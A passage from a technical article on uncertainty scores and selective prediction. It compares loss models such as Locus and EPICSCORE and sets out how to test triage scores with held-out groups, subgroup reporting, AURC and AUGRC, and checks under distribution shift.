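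A larger problem is that the label-variance baseline is a weak estimate of variance, not the disagreement of a deep ensemble. Barreto and colleagues trained one network to predict the average of Y² and another to predict the average of Y, then subtracted the square of the second prediction from the first. They trained both by minimizing absolute error, which leads a network to predict the median instead of the average. If the plausible outcomes at an input are all positive or all negative, the median of Y² is the square of the median of Y, so the difference would be zero however noisy the outcome was. The outcomes were standardized to average zero, so this applies to any house whose price is clearly above or below average. The test therefore shows that Locus beats this baseline, but leaves open how it compares with a good ensemble.

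Locus also uses up labelled data. In these experiments, the random forest trained on 40% of each dataset, and another 40% was used to fit and calibrate the loss model. A fair comparison with an ensemble might let the ensemble train on both parts.

The default rule, which accepts a case only if its 10% limit is within the tolerance, was much stricter than accepting 70% of cases. On house prices, with BART, it accepted 15.8% of cases. Of these, 5.0% had large losses, though the guarantee alone would have allowed up to 63%. On six of the 13 datasets, the median acceptance rate with BART was below 1%. This is reasonable when 30% of all losses exceed the tolerance and the loss model identifies few inputs where the risk is below 10%, but accepting so few cases saves little work.

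The error rate among accepted cases was erratic because there were so few of them. On "cycle", a median of 33% of the cases accepted with BART had large losses. With the adjustment for sparse regions, the median was 100%. Neither figure violates the guarantee, because the accepted cases were such a small share of the total.

### When can a second model do better than the first?

A classifier already provides an estimate of its own loss through its class probabilities. Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, worked out when a separate loss model can improve on it. Suppose a classifier gives a probability p to "yes" for a group of cases in which the true share of "yes" is q. With squared error as the loss,

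expected loss = p(1 − p) + (q − p)(1 − 2p)

The first term is the classifier's own estimate. The second term is the correction that a loss model could learn, and it is zero if the classifier is calibrated for that group.

If p is 0.1 and q is 0.3, the classifier's own estimate is 0.09, but the true expected loss is 0.25. A loss model that recognizes the group will predict this loss more accurately. But the team could then also correct the prediction from 0.1 to 0.3, which would lower the expected loss to 0.21. Gollakota and colleagues prove that beating the classifier's own loss estimate is about as hard as finding a group for which the classifier is miscalibrated. A loss model that beats the estimate also identifies such a group.

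In their experiments on credit defaults and bank marketing, loss models improved most on the classifier's own estimate of its loss when the classifier was badly calibrated for some groups. The gain was negligible for well-calibrated classifiers. They expect loss models to help more when given information the classifier lacked, such as a patient's history alongside an X-ray. Locus had more room to improve on its predictor in the tests above, because the random forest gave only a predicted value, with no estimate of its own loss.

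Song, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *COVER*, show how much a second source of information can add. They classified 30-second stretches of brain recordings from 20 people into sleep stages. The main model was a neural network that used the raw signal. A random forest classified the same stretches from hand-designed features, but only to help judge whether the network was right. They computed 37 numbers from the two models' outputs, including each model's confidence and several measures of disagreement, and trained a logistic regression on them to predict the network's errors. They tested it on people whose recordings were not used in training.

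| Score used to accept predictions | Errors among 20,639 accepted |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between the two models | 2,284 |
| The network's confidence | 1,467 |
| Learned from the network's outputs | 1,198 |
| Learned from both models' outputs | 867 |

Disagreement alone was the worst score, probably because the random forest was often the one that was wrong. Combining it with both models' confidence helped reduce errors by 41% compared with using the network's confidence alone. With a target of at most 5% errors among accepted predictions, the learned score raised average acceptance from 31.5% to 48.8%. Training the score to accept more cases at that error rate raised acceptance to 50.4%. Song and colleagues chose their thresholds using data from separate people but give no finite-sample guarantee, and 20 people is a small sample for judging how well the result will hold for other people.

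*DEGRE* (Nguyen Hong, Bach and colleagues, 2026) reports an even larger gain from a similar idea. It trains a small network on held-out cases to predict when an ensemble's diagnosis from a medical image will be wrong. The network's inputs are the ensemble's confidence, meaning its largest averaged class probability, and the ensemble's "disagreement". Across twelve datasets, the reported average AURC was 68.2% lower than the standard ensemble's.

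But their measure of disagreement is the entropy of the averaged probabilities, which cannot show whether the members agree. With two classes, this entropy is a function of the confidence, so it gives the small network no further information. The network can change the ranking only by learning that some more confident predictions are wrong more often than less confident ones, and that would not come from combining confidence with disagreement. With more than two classes, the entropy adds information about the other classes.

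Some of the results are also hard to interpret. On one set of head CT scans, AURC fell from 0.0334 to 0.0089 with five networks. The published percentages fit a test set of only 30 images, so the change depends on where about three errors fall in the ranking. On another set of brain haemorrhage scans, the system rejected 7.4% of the images and got 4.6% of the rest wrong. With those figures, AURC can be as low as about 0.0043 only if there were no errors among the rejected images. Nguyen Hong and colleagues report an AURC of 0.0043 but count nine failures among those images. The sleep study is therefore better evidence for learned error predictors. Nguyen Hong and colleagues also warn that distribution shift can harm their method.

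### What if the calibration data are sparse too?

A loss model learns from examples, so it has the same difficulty as the original predictor where there are none. If the insurer's calibration data contain no electric cars, the loss model has no errors on electric cars to learn from. It has to extrapolate, and it may predict small losses for these cars without evidence that the losses are small.

Instead of averaging the loss distributions from many posterior draws or dropout passes, Locus can optionally take a quantile of them, using a lower quantile where data are sparse. It measures sparsity by the distance to the 50th nearest case in the first half of the calibration data. At a typical distance, it uses roughly the median of the draws, and far from the data it approaches the 15th percentile. For example, if the draws give probabilities between 60% and 95% that the loss is below 500 euros,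 the adjusted estimate far from the data will be near the lower end of that range, which raises the upper limit on the loss.

The adjustment can work only if the draws differ. If they all give a 95% probability, every quantile is 95% and the limit stays the same, however far away the training data are. MC dropout, one of the two loss models in the tests, often fails to show more spread in gaps in the training data, as explained earlier. The final calibration step may also offset part of the increase, because it adjusts the level t to the typical case.

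In the 13-dataset test, the adjustment changed the share of large losses among accepted cases by only 1.6 percentage points at most, sometimes increasing it. On house prices, the share rose from 18.8% to 19.3% with BART and fell from 19.2% to 19.0% with dropout. These results give little evidence of how the adjustment performs in sparse regions, because the researchers split each dataset at random, so most test cases had similar cases in the calibration data. A proper test would hold out a whole region, as the gap splits for Bayesian neural networks did.

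Cabezas and colleagues took a related approach the year before with EPICSCORE, which produces prediction intervals. Standard conformal intervals for a numerical prediction have the form g(x) ± t, where t is a quantile of the absolute errors on calibration data, so their width is the same everywhere, even where there are no data. EPICSCORE instead fits a Bayesian model of the error given the input and calibrates it in the same way as Locus. If the loss is the absolute error and both methods use the same averaged loss model, half the width of the EPICSCORE interval equals the Locus limit U(x). Locus adds the comparison with a tolerance, the option of other losses and the adjustment based on distance.

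In an illustration with almost no training data between x = 7 and x = 8, the EPICSCORE interval widened in the gap, while the standard one stayed narrow. EPICSCORE also did well in tests on 13 datasets, but mostly because it predicted where errors are large, which does not require a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Cabezas and colleagues scored the intervals with a measure that penalizes both width and missed outcomes. On house prices, for example, the best version of EPICSCORE scored 27% better than intervals of constant width, but only 5% better than intervals scaled by an ordinary estimate of the error at each input. On the "star" dataset, constant-width intervals had the best average score, consistent with the finding that no method could rank the errors there.

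These tests also used random splits, and Cabezas and colleagues leave distribution shift to future work. The calibration step uses only the cases it has, so whether the interval widens in a gap in the data depends on the Bayesian model.

A team can therefore combine Locus with a distance check like those in the previous section, and review any case too far from the calibration data, whatever its predicted loss. The second Locus guarantee still holds, because rejecting more cases cannot increase the share that are both accepted and bad.

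## How should a score be tested before it decides which cases people review?

Suppose a team tests an uncertainty score on 1,000 cases with known outcomes. Of these, 900 lie in dense regions of the training data and 100 in sparse ones. The team has time to review 200 cases, so it picks the 200 with the highest scores.

| Region | Cases | Errors | Reviewed | Errors found | Accepted | Errors accepted |
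|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 900 | 45 (5%) | 190 | 36 | 710 | 9 (1.3%) |
| Sparse | 100 | 30 (30%) | 10 | 3 | 90 | 27 (30%) |
| All | 1,000 | 75 (7.5%) | 200 | 39 | 800 | 36 (4.5%) |

Overall, the error rate falls from 7.5% to 4.5%. In the sparse regions, however, the score does no better than chance, and 30% of the accepted predictions are still wrong. These 90 wrong predictions are three quarters of the remaining errors.

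The team could instead review all 100 sparse cases and the 100 dense cases with the highest scores. If those dense cases contained only a proportional share of the 36 errors, about 19, reviewers would find 49 errors instead of 39, and the error rate among accepted cases would be about 3.3%. But the team would notice the problem only if it reported the two regions separately.

A test that can reveal such failures has seven steps:

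1. Fix the loss, the tolerance and the review budget.
2. Hold out whole sparse groups or ranges, as well as random cases.
3. Compare the score with plain confidence, a distance score and a loss predictor.
4. Report the results by data density and by subgroup.
5. Inspect the confident errors.
6. Set the threshold on separate data.
7. Repeat the test when the inputs change.

### Decide what an error costs and what reviewers are for

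Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, tested language models on 15,000 questions, half of which a model should decline to answer, for example because information is missing. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses L points, and refusing an answerable question loses C points. If a model's answer to an answerable question is right with probability p, it should answer when

p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

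With C = 2, the model's confidence must be at least 73% if the penalty for a wrong answer is 10 and at least 97% if it is 100, so the two questions need different confidence thresholds.

GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61% for the older GPT-5. Its overall utility score was slightly lower (0.730 against 0.735) because it declined 62% of the questions it should have declined, while GPT-5 declined 80%. The penalties used to calculate the utility score came mostly from language models' judgments of how serious each error would be, so a hospital or an insurer would need to set its own penalties.

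Whoever sets the review budget also needs to decide what it is for. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction*, a study of students at risk of leaving a course, distinguishes between avoiding uncertain decisions and giving a fixed amount of attention to the students with the highest predicted risks. A student with a 95% predicted risk of leaving has a low uncertainty score but may need a tutor's attention more than a student at 50%.

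### Turn many local scores into one

A network that outlines tumours gives every pixel an uncertainty score, but deciding which images people should review requires one score per image. Reviewing individual pixels is rarely practical because the uncertain ones form scattered fragments, as *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* points out. Most teams average the scores over all the pixels, which can hide a small uncertain area.

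| Image | Average of all pixels | Average of the most uncertain 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Every pixel at 0.05 | 0.050 | 0.05 |
| 1% of pixels at 0.90, the rest at 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.90 |

The second image may contain a tumour that the network could not outline, but the plain average puts it behind the first image in the review queue.

*Better than Average* (Guarino, Winklmayr and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of combining pixel scores in ten test settings, including tissue slides, CT scans, street scenes and crops. In six settings, the plain average detected unfamiliar images about as well as random guessing. It was also among the worst methods for finding badly outlined images. It did well when the unfamiliar images had large uncertain areas, such as big malignant lung nodules.

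Averaging uncertainty over only the pixels above a fixed threshold can make an image's score fall when uncertainty rises everywhere. With a threshold of 0.7, two pixels with uncertainties of 0.90 and 0.65 give a score of 0.90, because only the first counts. If both rise by 0.10, to 1.00 and 0.75, both count and the score drops to 0.875.

The best method for finding bad outlines averaged the uncertainty of the most uncertain pixels, using as many pixels as the network had labelled as objects. This adapts to the size of the object, but there is nothing to average if the network finds no object, so such outputs need a separate rule. Guarino and colleagues also combined several summaries into one score that measures how unusual an image's summaries are compared with those of familiar images. This score worked well on most of the data but poorly for detecting unfamiliar colon-tissue slides. No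 method was best on all the data, so a team should choose one by testing them on its own validation images.

### Hold out groups as well as random cases

A random test set mostly contains cases like those in training. *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction* (2026) reports that referring the most uncertain 5% of brain scans raised accuracy from about 96% on all scans to 98% on the rest. The study calls its threshold only a "candidate operating point" because it had no unfamiliar scans to test. As an easy first check, it suggests reporting results separately for each of its three data sources.

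Results can change considerably with how the data are split into training and test sets. In *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, a model classified images of the digestive tract as normal or abnormal. With a random split, it was right on all of the 25% of test images with the most confident predictions. When the test images differed in resolution from the training images, it was right on 85.2% of the most confident quarter. It recognized only 61% of the abnormal images in that quarter, so most of the accuracy gained by keeping only confident predictions came from normal images.

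Leaving a whole group out of training tests a sparse region more directly. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* trained a model on four of five breast-cancer subtypes. The model's average entropy was 0.271 on the fifth subtype and 0.133 on familiar cases. The higher entropy on the fifth subtype is encouraging, but the averages don't show how many of those patients would score above a review threshold. For a numerical feature, a team can use a gap split, as in the earlier tests of Bayesian neural networks, or remove one end of the range to test extrapolation.

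The model in such a test differs from the final one, which would train on all the data. The test therefore shows how the method behaves in a gap in the training data, but the team still needs to test the final model on whatever cases it can find where data are sparse.

### Compare the score with cheaper ones

Plain confidence is a hard baseline to beat. In *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026) chose mutual information as their main score before testing. On 5,000 ultrasound images, the AURC (lower is better) was 0.045 for mutual information, 0.036 for the variance of the ensemble's predictions and 0.031 for plain confidence. With similar review loads, the mutual information policy advised against a biopsy for 0.39% of the malignant nodules and the confidence policy for 0.14%, though the uncertainty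 ranges overlapped.

*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) added a distance score to confidence and entropy. On ordinary photographs in ten classes, a learned combination of all three scores detected errors less well than confidence alone, with an AUROC of 0.881 compared with 0.923. Distance alone reached 0.822. However, the experiment used one training run and no unfamiliar images, where distance should help most. A fair comparison includes both random and held-out groups, and gives every method the same labelled data.

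An even simpler baseline can account for much of a score's gain. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* tested networks on scans from another source. For one network, discarding the 22 scans on which it had outlined nothing raised the average overlap with the experts' outlines from 0.366 to 0.450. Ranking by confidence added no further improvement until the system had referred about a fifth of the scans. When it referred 30%, the average overlap on the remaining scans reached 0.516. Two thirds of the referred tumours were smaller than 5 millilitres, so the accepted scans were easier and came from a different mix of patients.

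### Report the results for each group

Jones, Sagawa and colleagues showed that triage can help most people while leaving some worse off (*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, 2020). They tested five data sets: portraits, birds, chest X-rays, online comments and pairs of sentences. Each had a misleading cue. For example, many X-rays of patients with fluid around the lungs show a chest tube, which doctors use to treat it. A network that relies on the tube does badly on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

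The researchers formed groups from every combination of label and cue, then raised the confidence threshold below which the network abstained. Average accuracy rose on all five data sets. On the portraits, where the task was to recognize hair colour, accuracy in the worst group fell as the network abstained more. On the sentence pairs, when the network answered half the cases instead of all of them, the worst group's accuracy rose from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 to 20 percentage points. MC dropout gave similar results to softmax confidence.

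A wider gap could reflect the groups' different starting points. Jones and colleagues therefore compared the systems with a reference that kept the same numbers of right and wrong answers at each threshold but chose them at random, regardless of group. The systems did substantially worse than this reference on the worst-performing groups.

Their explanation uses a signed confidence, which is positive for right answers and negative for wrong ones. The system answers when the absolute value of this confidence exceeds the threshold. Suppose the signed confidence is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and its mean is 1 in group A and −0.25 in group B.

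| Threshold | Accuracy, group A | Accuracy, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 84% | 40% |
| 1 | 96% | 32% |
| 2 | 99% | 23% |

In group B, the most confident answers are mostly wrong, so a stricter threshold lowers accuracy. The researchers proved that for symmetric distributions with a common type of shape, including this one, raising the threshold increases accuracy if accuracy starts above 50% and decreases it if accuracy starts below 50%. When they trained networks to do well on the worst group, abstaining helped every group, but this training method requires group labels.

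Results varied more in later studies. *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria* (2021) found disparities in numerical predictions too, even in an artificial example that used the true conditional mean and variance. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025), which predicted pupils' answers, aimed to refer 20% of the predictions. The share referred was 19–22% for every gender group, but 15–18% for younger pupils and 22–29% for older ones.

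*The Margin Knows the Background* (Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta, 2026) examines models that match images with text. When one of them, OpenAI's CLIP, sorted birds into waterbirds and landbirds, reducing the target share of accepted images from 90% to 70% lowered the overall error rate from 27.9% to 24.6% but raised the worst group's from 57.2% to 60.8%.

A group's error rate can also look low because the system accepts very few of that group's cases, so the report should include each group's acceptance rate. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that confidence thresholds abstain most often on the smallest subgroups. This is the opposite of the failure in the 1,000-case example, and it may mean that people in those subgroups wait longer.

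Equal acceptance rates are not enough either, since a random score would also achieve them. Sahoo and colleagues therefore check whether a score does better than adding noise to the original score. One score evened out acceptance on one of their two data sets but, for CLIP, failed this check on the other.

None of the studies counted the training examples near each test case, so these groups can't be equated with sparse regions. To report results by density, a team can sort test cases by their distance to, say, the fiftieth-nearest training example. The team should not measure that distance using only the network's own features, which may make an unfamiliar case look familiar.

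Small groups need extra test cases. With 27 errors among 90 accepted cases, the true error rate could plausibly be between 22% and 40%. A random test set of 100 would contain only about ten cases from the sparse group. If the team adds more, it needs to weight each group by its expected share of cases in actual use when it calculates the overall error rate.

### What a single summary number hides

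AURC also counts the lowest levels of coverage, where the system accepts only a few cases. If it accepts one case and gets it wrong, the error rate is 100%. Traub and colleagues show in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* that this makes AURC give too much weight to the most confident errors. Their alternative, AUGRC, averages the share of all cases that the system both accepts and gets wrong. In the 1,000-case example, that share is 36/1,000, or 3.6%, after 200 reviews.

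The next table shows how much one error among 1,000 cases adds to each measure.

| Position of the error (1 = most confident) | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0075 | 0.0010 |
| 100 | 0.0023 | 0.0009 |
| 500 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 |

The choice of measure can affect which scores and methods look best. When Traub and colleagues replaced AURC with AUGRC, the top three of 13 confidence scores changed on five of six data sets. In one comparison, AURC favoured a method with lower accuracy and a worse ranking, largely because the other method made a few confident errors.

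AUGRC can still hide a failure in a sparse region. For right-or-wrong predictions with accuracy a, it equals

(1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + (1 − a)² / 2

Two systems with the same accuracy and AUROC therefore have the same AUGRC, even if one makes all its confident errors in a single group. In the bird tests, the score with the better AUGRC also had far larger differences in acceptance between groups. The area under the curve can also be a poor guide for a team with a fixed review budget. Toure and Stephens note that a method that does well at 50–70% coverage may have the better area and still be worse at 80%.

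### Look at the confident errors

Someone should then look at the individual errors with the lowest uncertainty scores. In a set of photographs sorted into ten classes, most of the errors that Traub and colleagues inspected were ambiguous images or had the wrong label, so correcting the labels may be the right response there. Several confident errors with the same measurement mark or the same missing feature would instead suggest that the model relies on a shortcut. A cluster of errors far from the training data would be a reason to add a distance check or collect new examples.

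Rabanser and Papernot say a system can fall short of perfect triage because the outcomes are noisy, the model fits poorly, the score ranks cases badly, the sample is too small or something changes between testing and use. Of these problems, a better score would fix only the bad ranking.

### Set the threshold on separate data

If a team tries many thresholds on the test set and reports the best, its error rate will look too low. Sadib and colleagues avoided this by choosing thresholds on separate images. In each of five rounds, they used 3,000 images for training, 400 to decide when to stop training, 200 for calibration and 400 for choosing thresholds, then tested on 1,000 others. They aimed for 95% of biopsy recommendations to be for malignant nodules and averaged 95.1%. The share of images sent to radiologists was less stable, ranging from 23% to 39% between rounds.

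When most scores are nearly equal, a small change in the threshold can greatly change the number of cases people review. *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?* (2025) found many scores bunched this way near zero. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) checks thresholds directly by setting one for each of several target error rates and measuring how far the test results are from those targets.

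To show with 95% confidence that a threshold keeps the error rate below 5%, a team needs at least 59 accepted cases with no errors, even if it tests only one threshold. Gogulapati allowed for testing 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size, which raises the minimum to 171. With 250 calibration images, the distance score could not meet the 5% target at any threshold. To make the same claim about a sparse region, the team needs at least 59 error-free accepted cases from that region.

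### Repeat the test when the inputs change

Sadib and colleagues also applied their thresholds, unchanged, to 614 images from another collection. The share of images sent to radiologists rose from 31% to 63%, and the share of biopsy recommendations that were for malignant nodules fell from 95% to 62.4%. Only 38% of the new nodules were malignant, compared with 71% of the original ones, which would have lowered the second figure to about 83% if the system had treated benign and malignant images as before. The rest of the drop came from worse performance on the new images.

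The hospital would have seen the doubled review load immediately, without knowing any diagnoses. But a score that stays low on new inputs gives no such warning, so reviewers also need to check a random sample of accepted cases. With the true outcomes, the team can calculate the growth ratio to check whether uncertainty has kept up with error. Any guarantee from a calibrated loss limit also needs new calibration data after a shift.

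The sample should include extra cases from sparse regions. In the 1,000-case example, ten cases drawn from all accepted cases would include only about one from a sparse region. If all ten came from sparse regions, they would include at least one error about 97% of the time.
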